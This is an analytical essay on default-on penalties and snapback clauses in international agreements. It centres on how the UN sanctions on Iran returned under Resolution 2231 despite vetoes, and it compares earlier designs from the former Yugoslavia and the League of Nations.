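# Default-on penalties in international agreements and whether they bind a state that can veto

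## What a default-on penalty is and where a veto can still stop it

A default-on penalty is a sanction in an international agreement that takes effect after an alleged breach unless someone decides to stop it. Most international penalties are default-off, meaning they take effect only if some body votes to impose them. The choice between the two matters most where a single state has a veto, the power to block such a vote alone. An accused state that has a veto, or an ally with one, has little to fear from a default-off penalty, even when the breach is obvious.

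Clauses with a default-on element exist in trade law, the European Union's budget rules and recent draft treaties on artificial intelligence. One type is the "snapback", a default-on penalty that restores measures that were lifted or suspended. The best-known example is the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. Russia and China opposed it and still deny that it has legal effect. Iran, however, has no veto. It is harder to say whether a default-on penalty can bind a state that can block later decisions, and the answer depends first on the voting rules of the UN Security Council.

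### How the Security Council votes

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and each has a veto; the other ten serve two-year terms. Article 41 of the UN Charter allows the Council to order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic relations. Under Article 25, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, so sanctions under Article 41 bind even states that had no seat on the Council when it voted.

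The veto comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. On any matter other than procedure, a Security Council decision needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". One permanent member can thus defeat a draft that the other fourteen members support. In practice, as the legal scholar Jean Galbraith notes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), a draft with nine votes in favour and no veto passes even if permanent members abstain.

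Article 27(3) contains a narrow rule against judging one's own case. A party to a dispute must abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), which covers settlement through regional bodies. Article 41, which covers sanctions, is in Chapter VII, so a permanent member facing sanctions may vote on them and can block them with its own negative vote.

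The UN Charter does not say how a Security Council resolution ends, so sanctions without an expiry date stay in force until the Council passes another resolution to end them, which any permanent member can veto. In 1993 the international lawyer David Caron named this the "reverse veto". The United States had this power over the sanctions on Iraq after the first Gulf War and kept the Council from easing them. Caron proposed that resolutions include a rule allowing a super-majority of the Council to end them, with no veto. According to Galbraith (2015), in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*, Caron raised the idea with a lawyer at one permanent member's mission and got a "quick and dismissive" reaction.

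In 2015, UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If a state in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another participant is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments, the Council must vote within 30 days on a draft to *continue* the relief. If that draft fails, the old sanctions apply again. *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) describes this as the mirror image of an ordinary vote. The rules on who can vote and who can veto are the same, but the Council votes on whether to continue relief instead of whether to impose sanctions.

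| Situation | Question before the Council | Effect of one permanent member's "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default-off sanctions | Impose the sanctions? | No sanctions |
| Sanctions already in force, no end date | End the sanctions? | Sanctions stay |
| Snapback under Resolution 2231 | Continue the relief? | Sanctions return |

The phrase "reverse veto" has since shifted in meaning from the second row to the third. Sedehi (2026) writes in *UN Sanctions on Iran* that the drafters of the snapback wanted a reverse veto, meaning that any permanent member can bring sanctions back by voting against the relief. Caron meant that any permanent member can keep a measure in force by voting against ending it. In both cases a "no" vote results in a sanction, which presumably explains the shared name. The politics are nearly opposite, though. Caron wanted to take a power away from the permanent members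 and give elected members more say, whereas Resolution 2231 gave each permanent member the decisive power individually.

### The parts of a trigger clause

Galbraith calls the device "trigger termination", meaning a clause that authorises an actor other than the Council to end all or part of a resolution. The clause in Resolution 2231 is a penalty because it ends the relief. She divides any such clause into three components: who may trigger the termination, what standard that actor must apply, and how long after the trigger the termination takes effect.

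Under Resolution 2231, seven states could trigger the snapback: the five permanent members, Germany and, in theory, Iran. The European Union took part in the deal but could not trigger it, because the text refers to a participant *State*. Drafters could give this power to others, such as two permanent members acting together, a majority of the Council, the UN Secretary-General or another international organisation. The Council had given officials a similar role before. Resolution 1267 of 1999 provided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. A 1994 resolution on the former Yugoslavia came closer to a snapback. It paused certain sanctions for 100 days, but the pause could end within five days if the Secretary-General made certain findings.

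The standard is what an actor must believe or show to trigger the penalty. Resolution 2231 set a low standard, since the notifying state only had to "believe" that there was significant non-performance. Galbraith reads this as requiring good faith, because otherwise the words would mean nothing. If good faith is demonstrably absent, she argues, other states have grounds to treat the trigger as void. Her general rule is that the looser the check on the actor, the tighter the standard should be. By that rule, she judges the Iran clause lawful, but only narrowly.

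A standard can also be a number. The draft AI treaties measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A number is harder to dispute than a belief, provided that someone can measure the computation.

Resolution 2231 set a thirty-day delay, during which a state that had given notice could withdraw it. This gives the parties time to bargain, but it also gives the target time to prepare. Galbraith gives the example of a clause that ends permission to use force sixty days after it is triggered, which might lead the armies concerned to escalate sharply to reach their goals in time. A state that expects sanctions in a month has similar reasons to hurry its shipments and move its money.

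Her list needs a fourth component, the stopping vote, which is the decision that would prevent a triggered penalty from taking effect. She mentions it when describing the Iran clause but does not count it separately. It belongs on the list because the rules for this vote determine how automatic the penalty is. Under Resolution 2231, stopping the penalty required nine votes in favour and no veto. As Sievers and Daws (2020) pointed out in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, the vote could fail for lack of either, so the elected members mattered too. In September 2025, the draft resolution got four votes, according to Mishra (2025) in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, so it would have failed even without a veto.

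A stricter rule is reverse consensus, under which a measure goes through unless every member, including the one that asked for it, agrees to reject it. Sievers and Daws report that a few of the Council's sanctions committees have sometimes worked in a similar way, which they call "negative consensus", to escape paralysis. A rule that let a simple majority stop the penalty would be much weaker. The penalty would still be default-on, but a target with enough supporters could block it.

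### The veto holder as protector and as target

A state with a veto can block a default-off penalty, because the penalty applies only if the Security Council votes to impose it. Under a default-on clause like the one in Resolution 2231, the penalty applies unless the Council votes to stop it. That vote needs nine members in favor and no objection from any permanent member, and the accused state's own veto cannot help it get either, which is why the design is attractive. On paper, the clause works the same way whether the veto holder wants to protect another state or itself. If Russia were the target, it would have one of the nine votes it needed, and France alone could block the resolution.

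A protector, such as Russia or China in the case of Iran, agrees in advance to a possible penalty on another state, and loses some trade and prestige if the penalty is imposed. If the veto holder were itself the target, it would have to agree beforehand to a penalty on its own economy, and it is debatable whether the Council could lawfully bind a permanent member this way. It would also be a large state able to retaliate. The Iranian snapback shows that the voting procedure can work against the wishes of a veto holder protecting another state, but not whether it would work when the veto holder's own interests are at stake.

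### Five points of resistance

Removing the veto from the later vote takes away one way for a powerful state to resist a default-on penalty. The state can still resist when others ask it to accept the clause, when the penalty is triggered, when states vote on whether to stop it, and in the bodies that apply it. It can also rely on other states' reluctance to carry out the penalty, or withdraw from the agreement.

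Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a default-on penalty before it is created. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, complained in 2015 that the Iran clause set a precedent for defeating the veto of all the permanent members, including the United States. Sievers and Daws replied that the snapback was part of a substantive resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed, and that the same would almost certainly be true of any later clause of the kind. A procedural resolution could not defeat the veto either, because the Council has no power to amend the Charter, and an amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members. This seems right, and it means that nobody can impose a default-on penalty on a permanent member by surprise, since each keeps one full veto when the clause is created.

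In Galbraith's account, states accept such clauses to manage risk. A government that doubts a deal will sign more readily if it can undo its part later, and the states that wanted to hold Iran to its commitments would not have given up the sanctions without a way to restore them. She also allows that leaders may have domestic reasons to bind themselves. Most of her reasons, though, concern a state that will be able to trigger the clause. They apply much less well to a state that others will use it against, and such a state can be expected to bargain for a demanding standard, a long delay or an early expiry date. The Iran clause, for example, was set to last ten years.

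Once a clause exists, the next way to stop the penalty is to deny that the clause was triggered. In 2020 the United States, which had left the Iran deal two years earlier, claimed that it could still start the snapback. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, reported that 13 of the Council's 15 members told the Council's president that Washington had no standing to do so. Although the United States was a permanent member, its attempt failed because almost every other member refused to recognise its notification. The sanctions did not return until three European states acted five years later. A clause that depends on a notification therefore also depends on some shared view of who may give one.

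Pressure can also work earlier, on the state that can trigger the penalty. Galbraith expected that such states would often hold back, since a single state that brings down a deal faces political backlash, and the threat may be more useful than carrying it out. Against a great power, the state would also risk retaliation. An inspectorate that must report what it finds is less exposed to this pressure than a government that must decide whether to accuse a major trading partner, though a powerful state may have other ways to pressure inspectors.

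The implementing bodies are the committees, panels, courts and inspectors needed to apply and monitor a penalty. In the Iran design, the sanctions came back by default, but much of their implementation still required consent. According to Sedehi, a proposal from the chair of the Council's committee on the Iran sanctions stands if no member objects within ten days. Even the agenda needs consensus. Any one member can therefore stop the committee from listing a new company or taking up a violation. The panels of experts that investigate evasion need the Council to renew their mandates, and each renewal is an ordinary default-off vote, subject to veto.

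Russia used such a vote in March 2024 to end fourteen years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Russia and China did the same to the panel for Iran on 17 September 2026, vetoing a draft that had eleven votes in favour. Britain's ambassador insisted afterwards that the sanctions remained fully in force, and on the Western reading of the law they do, but there is no longer an official body to report who breaks them. States can build a substitute outside the Council. According to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), one option is to copy the monitoring team that a group of governments set up after the North Korea panel closed. Such a team can publish what it finds, but it lacks the Council's authority, and the states it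 accuses will call it partisan.

Even a well-staffed sanctions regime depends on other governments to stop ships, freeze accounts and refuse licences. Article 25 obliges them to do so, but a permanent member that calls the penalty unlawful gives them a reason not to. RUSI's *Snapback*, an analysis from the London defence institute, predicted that Moscow and Beijing would refuse to comply and that their refusal would make others feel free to refuse too. Sedehi also thinks many states may cite the legal dispute and decline to apply the Iran sanctions. The problem would very likely be worse if the target were a great power, because refusing to trade with it would cost other states far more than refusing to trade with Iran.

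A state's last resort is to withdraw, and how much that achieves depends on whether the penalty's legal basis is inside the treaty. International law lets a state leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms. If the penalty is the loss of benefits under the treaty, a state that withdraws loses them anyway but faces no further penalty. If the notice period for withdrawal is shorter than the delay before the penalty, the state can leave before the penalty takes effect. Iran could not have escaped its penalty by quitting the nuclear deal, because the measures that returned were Security Council resolutions with a legal basis outside the deal. Withdrawal can also end a state's own right to trigger the penalty. Nearly the whole Council thought the United States had lost that right by leaving the deal in 2018.

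### What this does to deterrence

A penalty deters if the accused expects it to cost more than the breach brings in. With invented numbers, suppose that a breach is worth 10 to a state and that the full penalty would cost it 40. The penalty lands only if three things happen in turn: somebody detects the breach, somebody who has detected it pulls the trigger, and, after the trigger, other states carry the penalty out. Then

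expected penalty = detection × triggering × carrying out × cost.

With chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 40 = 11.2. This exceeds the gain of 10 from the breach, so a state that weighs only these two amounts will comply. If the chance that the penalty is carried out falls to 0.4, the expected penalty drops to 8.96 and breaching becomes the better choice. The two amounts are equal when that chance is about 0.45. If the penalty instead needs a vote that the target can veto, the chance that it takes effect is zero, so the expected penalty is also zero, however good the inspectors are.

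In this example, making the penalty default-on raises the expected penalty from 0 to 11.2. But the default rule affects only the step from a known breach to a penalty in force. It doesn't raise the chance that other states carry the penalty out, and a modest fall in that chance undoes the deterrent. A harsher penalty may not restore it, because it is usually also a greater burden on the states that must apply it. If the penalty rises to 60 and the chance of carrying it out drops to 0.25 as a result, the expected penalty is 8.4, lower than before.

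## Iran: UN sanctions that returned without a vote

### Forerunners in the former Yugoslavia

During the war in Bosnia, the Security Council wrote its first sanctions that could return by default. It had imposed a broad embargo on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), and in 1994 it wanted to reward the government in Belgrade for closing its border with Bosnia to everything except food, medicine and clothing. Resolution 943 therefore suspended, for 100 days, only the restrictions on passenger flights to Belgrade, a ferry to Italy, and sporting and cultural exchanges. The UN Secretary-General had to report every thirty days on whether the border was still shut, and immediately if he had evidence that it was not. If he reported that Belgrade was no longer keeping it shut, the suspension would end on the fifth working day after the report, "unless the Security Council decides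 to the contrary".

A year later the Council applied the idea to nearly the whole embargo. According to UN Press (1995), the UN's press service, the Council adopted Resolution 1022 (1995) unanimously, one day after the parties initialled the Dayton peace agreement for Bosnia. The resolution suspended the sanctions indefinitely but left two ways for them to return. First, they would return on the fifth day if the Secretary-General reported that Belgrade had not signed the agreement on the appointed date, although the other parties were ready to. The paragraph setting out this condition does not mention a Council vote to stop the return. Second, they would return five days after a report that Belgrade or the Bosnian Serbs were "failing significantly to meet their obligations", unless the Council decided otherwise. That report could come from either the High Representative, the civilian official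 in charge of carrying out the peace, or the commander of the international force.

Both resolutions let officials trigger the sanctions, so a government that wanted to protect Belgrade, as Russia often did, had no proposal to veto. It could only try to win a vote of its own within five days. It might still have been able to pressure the officials, since the force commander's report had to pass through "the appropriate political authorities", presumably the governments behind the force. In the end, Belgrade signed, Bosnia held elections, and the Security Council ended the sanctions in 1996 with Resolution 1074 (UN Security Council, 1996).

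### The clause in Resolution 2231

The Iran clause gave the trigger to governments instead. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), relief began once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran had taken the agreed steps. Paragraph 7 then terminated the earlier sanctions resolutions, whereas the Council had only suspended the Yugoslav ones. The snapback therefore had to revive rules that were no longer in force. Paragraphs 11 and 12 do this in four steps:

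1. A state in the nuclear deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance.
2. Any Council member may put forward a draft resolution to continue the relief. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notification.
4. If no such draft has passed, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, "in the same manner as they applied before".

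Only the adoption of a resolution can stop the sanctions from returning, so holding no vote has the same effect as a failed vote. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each veto such a resolution. Paragraph 12 also allows the Council to "decide otherwise", for example by granting a delay, but that decision also needs nine votes and no veto.

The easier way out is for the state that gave notice to withdraw it by telling the Council, under paragraph 13, that the problem is solved. Neither Iran nor its supporters can make that declaration. Under paragraphs 14 and 15, returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier, a provision meant to reassure companies. But it covers only work consistent with the deal, Resolution 2231 and "the previous resolutions", so it gives little protection to a contract that the old sanctions would have forbidden.

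The clause also had an end date. Under paragraph 8, the whole resolution would lapse ten years after the deal's "Adoption Day", which fell on 18 October 2015, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. Under paragraph 9, however, the resolution would not lapse if the old sanctions had already returned, an exception that became important later. The expiry date and a paragraph disclaiming any precedent probably made the clause easier for Russia and China to accept. UN Press' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records that the vote to adopt the resolution was unanimous.

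The deal, which the Council annexed to the resolution, describes a slower route. A state with a complaint first takes it to the Joint Commission, a body made up of the deal's participants, which has 15 days to consider it. Foreign ministers may then take another 15 days, and a three-member Advisory Board can give a non-binding opinion in the same period. The Joint Commission has five more days to consider that opinion. Under the deal, the complaint goes to the Security Council only after these 35 days, and the 30-day clock then starts. The resolution only "encourages" states to use this procedure, and neither text clearly states whether a notification is valid without it.

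### A penalty that could fall only on Iran

Resolution 2231 lets a participant complain about "another JCPOA participant", which could mean any of them, but the consequence under paragraph 12 is always the return of sanctions on Iran. If Iran had formally accused the United States of non-performance, it would have started the countdown to renewed sanctions on itself.

In May 2018 the United States left the deal and restored the national sanctions it had promised to keep lifted. This triggered no UN measure against the United States. The deal let Iran complain to the Joint Commission and, if that failed, stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Iran began to reduce its compliance about a year later. Reducing compliance was its only remedy, and doing so gave the other side evidence of non-performance to put before the Security Council.

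In 2015 the United States and the other four permanent members, all of which hold a veto, voted for a default-on penalty that did not apply to them. Their votes are therefore no evidence that any of the five would accept such a clause against itself.

### The failed American attempt of 2020

The United States tried to use the clause two years after leaving the deal. On 20 August 2020 it notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran, describing itself as "one of the JCPOA participants identified in paragraph 10". That paragraph lists the states by name, including the United States, and labels them '(the "JCPOA participants")'.

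Richard Goldberg's *Debunking the Legal Argument Against a U.S. Snapback* (2020) defended the claim. Goldberg, a former White House National Security Council official, advises on sanctions at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the Washington institute that published the paper. He argued that the phrase was a defined term, like those in contracts, and that the UN Security Council had fixed its meaning in 2015 without providing for any change. The United States therefore kept its rights under the resolution, he argued, even after leaving the deal, which was a separate political agreement. He also cited President Obama's assurance that no other state could block an American snapback.

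Twenty-two international lawyers took the opposite view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States' Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020). In their reading, a "participant State" must be taking part in the deal when it gives notice. The American president's memorandum of May 2018 was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA", and the United States had attended no meetings under the deal since. They thought it absurd that the Council would give rights to participants and let a state keep them after renouncing its participation. The defined-term argument has some force, because drafters who list states by name usually mean those states. Still, the lawyers' reading better fits the resolution's purpose, which was to get the deal carried out.

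France, Germany and the United Kingdom called the notification "incapable of having legal effect". Russia and China agreed, and added that the United States had forfeited its rights by violating the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the American claim. Indonesia, which held the rotating presidency, polled the members, found no consensus and took no further action.

Goldberg objected that this reversed the normal order. He thought Russia or China should have had to propose a motion against the notification, which the United States could then have tried to defeat with a "double veto", first vetoing the decision to treat the question as procedural and then vetoing the question itself. Indonesia's approach left Washington with nothing to veto. It also showed that, although sanctions return automatically after a valid notification, Resolution 2231 does not specify who decides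 whether a notification is valid. In 2020, an elected member in the chair and a large majority effectively decided this against the wishes of a permanent member.

### The votes of September 2025

By 2025 the deal had largely collapsed. It had limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kg of material enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, but the IAEA later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. In June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors check its nuclear material. That month Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States joined in by striking the enrichment plant at Fordow.

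France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. Unlike the United States in 2020, all three were still in the deal. The Republic of Korea, which held the presidency in September, put forward the draft to continue the relief. Before the vote on 19 September, Russia said there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for the snapback, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It then voted for the draft, and Mishra lists China, Algeria and Pakistan as the other supporters. Nine members voted against (Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States), while Guyana and the Republic of Korea abstained.

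A week later, Russia and China tried to use the Council's power to decide otherwise. Their draft would have extended the relief for six months, according to UN Media's *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*. It failed on 26 September by the same count as before, with four in favour, nine against and two abstentions. UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* shows that no member had changed its position. The supporters of relief were five votes short both times.

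The thirty days ended at midnight Greenwich Mean Time between 27 and 28 September. It was still the evening of the 27th in New York, so accounts differ on the date. From that moment, according to the three European governments and the United States, every UN member again had to observe an arms embargo on Iran, stop trade in missile technology and freeze the assets of listed people and companies.

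### Whether the European trigger was valid

Russia, China and Iran maintain that the sanctions never returned. Their case, which Sedehi examines, begins with the dispute procedure. The deal expects a notification to describe good-faith efforts to "exhaust the dispute resolution process", and they argue that the resolution and its annex form a single text. Sievers and Daws report that the Europeans opened the procedure in January 2020, but the participants then extended the time limit without setting a new deadline. According to Sedehi, the Joint Commission never met on the complaint and the later steps never followed. The Europeans had themselves earlier criticised Iran for reducing its compliance without completing the same procedure.

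The best answer is in the wording of the resolution. In paragraph 11 the Council "decides" that a notification starts the thirty-day clock, and the only condition is what the notifying state believes. In paragraph 10 it only "encourages" use of the deal's procedure. Goldberg made the same argument for the United States in 2020. The Europeans rejected the American notification that year because the United States was no longer a participant, so they can rely on this part of his argument without contradicting themselves. The binding paragraph should probably prevail over the encouragement, though the annex gives Russia and China a respectable argument.

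This disagreement mattered because time was short. If the procedure was compulsory and each step took its full time, the Europeans needed 35 days before the notification and 30 days after it, or 65 in total. To finish by 18 October, they would have had to start afresh by about 14 August. A full procedure started on 28 August would have run until 1 November. On the Russian and Chinese reading, then, the three governments could no longer validly use the clause by the time they did, unless the process they had opened in 2020 counted.

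Iran also accused the Europeans of bad faith. On 9 September 2025, twelve days after the notification, it signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA in Cairo. Its foreign minister told the Council that he had since reached an understanding with his French counterpart, and that the Europeans had dropped it under American pressure. Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay* reports that France's ambassador told the Council on 19 September, a week before the minister spoke, that the three European foreign ministers had met the Iranian minister twice since the process began and remained willing to negotiate. It is hard to judge from outside what either side offered. But the resolution requires only that the notifying state believed Iran was not performing its commitments, and a stockpile far above the agreed enrichment limit made that easy to believe.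 Iran's real defence is that it exceeded the limit in response to the American withdrawal. That may excuse the non-performance, but it does not show that the Europeans doubted it had occurred.

Iran, Russia and China also complained that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. The Europeans had promised to help make the sanctions relief usable for trade and finance, but European companies followed American sanctions, and European governments added restrictions of their own. The three objecting governments' joint letter quotes a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, that a party which does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. In reply, France told the Council in 2026 that it had never violated its obligations. Sedehi points out that the Court has repeatedly refused to treat a claimant's lack of "clean hands" as a reason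 to dismiss a claim at the preliminary stage, though it has left open whether the argument could succeed later in a case. He thinks the complaint works better as an appeal to reciprocity and good faith. The legal argument also has a practical problem, because if any breach by a notifying state cancelled its right to give notice, the accused state could almost always find one, and the clause would seldom work.

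The argument that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 adds little to the others. The snapback was due three weeks earlier, and under paragraph 9 the resolution does not lapse if the old sanctions have already returned. The expiry date matters only if the notification was invalid for some other reason. In that case it settles the question, because there would be no relief left to withdraw and no clause for withdrawing it.

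The resolution does not assign any court or other body to rule on these questions. In practice, officials and Council majorities have acted as if the notification was valid. The web page of the Council's Iran sanctions committee now describes the sanctions as reimposed. Russia wrote to the Secretary-General to demand the removal of that notice, arguing that UN staff must not take sides when the Council disagrees. In 2020 the majority had treated that year's notification as invalid, and the same text produced no sanctions. In both years, permanent members lost the argument about validity despite having a veto.

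### What two vetoes could still block

The return of the old resolutions restored at least the legal basis for the bodies that had supervised them. Resolution 1737 of 2006 created a sanctions committee, usually called the 1737 Committee, on which every Council member sits. Resolution 1929 of 2010 added a panel of experts to investigate violations. Sievers and Daws wrote in 2020 that a snapback would presumably revive the committee and probably lead to a new panel, although Resolution 2231 did not mention either point.

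Neither body has functioned. The committee needs a chair to propose decisions, and its members choose the chair by consensus. By mid-September 2026 they had still not agreed on one, according to The National, and the committee could do no work. The dispute has also affected other committees, because the Council normally distributes all committee chairs as a package. Pakistan proposed separating the Iran committee from the rest so that the others could get their chairs. The consensus rule helps Russia and China, because governments that want an Iran committee must hold up other business to insist on one.

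The expert panel met similar resistance. In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates, and diplomats told The National that Russia and China rejected all of them. The wording of Resolution 2231 of 2015 may have made the panel more fragile. Paragraph 7 ended seven earlier resolutions, but paragraph 12 brings back only six of them. It omits Resolution 2224 of 2015, which last renewed the panel's mandate. In any case, the revived panel needed another renewal after a year, and that required an ordinary vote.

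On 17 September 2026, the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate of the expert panel serving the sanctions committee, and Russia and China vetoed the request. The Iranian news agency Mehr News reports in *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* that the Russian ambassador said his government considered the committee illegitimate and so could not extend the panel's mandate. China's ambassador repeated that the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue had ended when Resolution 2231 expired. The American delegate said the two countries vetoed the renewal because the experts would have exposed forbidden military cooperation between Iran and its partners.

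These explanations are compatible, but the North Korean case suggests that Russia and China would probably have had reason to obstruct the Iran panel even if they had accepted that the sanctions were valid. Russia's veto in March 2024 ended the monitoring of the North Korea sanctions, although those sanctions had never depended on a disputed snapback. After the Iran vote, Britain's ambassador compared the two cases and accused Russia of obtaining North Korean missiles and Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. The American delegate added that states had delayed or refused the appointment of experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic.

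Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, which need nine votes. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to prevent a Council meeting on the Iran sanctions and lost by eleven votes to two (UN Press, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). They lost another procedural vote on 10 September while resisting a new attempt to restart the Iran sanctions committee (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

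| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue the relief? | 4 | 9 | 2 | No; the clock runs on |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the relief by six months? | 4 | 9 | 2 | No; sanctions return |
| March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 10 September 2026 | Hold another meeting? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
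| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The three votes of 2026 had identical counts, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained each time. Only the panel vote failed, because it was the only one a veto could stop. The majority can therefore keep the sanctions on the Council's agenda and discuss them in public, but it cannot appoint anyone to investigate violations. After the September veto, France announced that it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. A team modelled on the one that replaced the North Korea panel would include France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

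### What changed for Iran

The UN has no working committee or panel, and so no independent investigators to establish which governments apply the sanctions. As a rough guide, the 2026 votes suggest that eleven Council members accept the sanctions as law, two do not, and two avoid the question. The votes do not show whether the governments that accept the sanctions stop shipments and freeze accounts. The roughly 180 UN members outside the Council did not vote. Sedehi doubts that many of them will act, but notes that any state that wants to restrict dealings with Iran can now cite the UN resolutions as its authority.

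The evidence on arms is equally thin. Western accusations about drones and military cooperation come from governments in open conflict with Iran or Russia, and the drone transfers to Russia began years before the snapback. Without reliable figures for the period after September 2025, neither the accusations nor the earlier transfers show that the restored embargo has failed to stop such trade. The panel was supposed to collect that kind of evidence.

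Iran's wider economic troubles are also poor evidence of the snapback's effect. The restored UN measures deal mainly with weapons, missiles, nuclear technology and the assets of listed people and companies. American sanctions are much broader, covering banking, oil sales, shipping and ports. The United States restored them in 2018, seven years before the snapback, and has kept adding to them. On the day of the September 2026 veto, Gulf News reports, Washington also sanctioned two companies that it accused of moving money for Iran through digital currencies. By then a war in Iran had lasted more than six months. A fall in Iranian trade after September 2025 could have come from any of these causes, but the American sanctions and the war are much likelier causes than the snapback.

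Timing also makes it hard to judge how the snapback affected Iran's nuclear conduct. Since the attacks of June 2025, inspectors have not been able to verify what happened to Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. Britain says Iran has admitted them to none of its nuclear sites except the Bushehr power station, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The inspectors lost access more than two months before the European notification, so the snapback cannot have caused the loss, and the return of sanctions has not ended it. The threat of sanctions may have had more effect than the sanctions themselves. Iran signed the Cairo agreement with the IAEA during the thirty-day delay, when a concession could still have persuaded the Europeans to withdraw their notice. One agreement in a month of intense diplomacy is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that a default-on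 penalty gives its holders most of their bargaining power before it takes effect.

The clearest effect of the snapback is that the Council now starts with sanctions in place. Without it, Resolution 2231 would have lapsed on 18 October 2025, and any new UN sanctions would have needed Russian and Chinese consent. The restored sanctions no longer have an expiry date, and on the Western reading only a new Council decision can end them. The American ambassador explained her "no" vote in September 2025 by saying that diplomacy could still remove the sanctions later, but the United States, France and the United Kingdom could each veto that decision. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. Russia and China, which voted against it along with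 Niger, could not block the referral because no member has a veto on that board, but they can still veto any new measure the Council might adopt in response.

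## The League of Nations and the Baruch Plan: punishing great powers without a veto

Unlike Resolution 2231, two older designs exposed permanent members to sanctions, at least on paper. The founding treaty of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of it. In 1935 members imposed part of that penalty on Italy, a great power with a permanent seat on the League's Council. In 1946 the United States proposed a treaty on atomic energy under which no veto could protect a violator, but the Soviet Union never accepted it.

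### A penalty that began with the breach itself

The Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations, required members to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the Council, and to wait three months after the outcome before going to war. Members also promised not to attack a state that complied with a ruling or with a unanimous Council report. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of these promises automatically committed an act of war against all the others. They undertook "immediately" to end all trade and financial relations with it and to stop its citizens from trading with people in any other state, including states outside the League.

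Article 16 was more automatic than the Iran clause. A breach triggered the penalties immediately, and the Covenant provided for no vote to stop them. This mattered because Article 5 required unanimity for most decisions, which gave every member at the meeting a veto over them. Other parts of Article 16 were default-off. The Council could only recommend how much military force each member should contribute, and it needed a vote to expel the offender, though the offender's own vote did not count. A member could not escape by resigning, because it first had to give two years' notice and meet its obligations.

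The Covenant let the parties to a dispute go to war after three months if the other Council members failed to agree on a report. It also named nobody to decide whether a member had broken its promises.

### The resolutions of 1921

Small states worried about Article 16 from the start. Taylor's *Economic Sanctions and International Security* (1925) describes how the Scandinavian governments sought exemptions for members that would be in danger if they joined a blockade. Sweden feared that a blockaded great power might occupy a small neighbour to protect its economic interests there. The League appointed a commission to work out how the article should operate, and on 4 October 1921 its Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions as provisional guidance.

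The fourth resolution filled the second gap by giving each member the duty "to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred. A member that found a breach still had to act, or it would violate the treaty. But a government that preferred to keep trading could conclude that there had been no breach, and nobody had the authority to overrule it.

Taylor shows that the delegates understood the choice they were making. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia wanted the Council alone to find a breach and order the penalty. Carlo Schanzer of Italy also thought it dangerous to let each state decide when to start a blockade. The Dutch and British delegates and Lord Robert Cecil, who represented South Africa, wanted each state to judge for itself, and their view prevailed. Cecil expected the Council's opinion to bind members morally.

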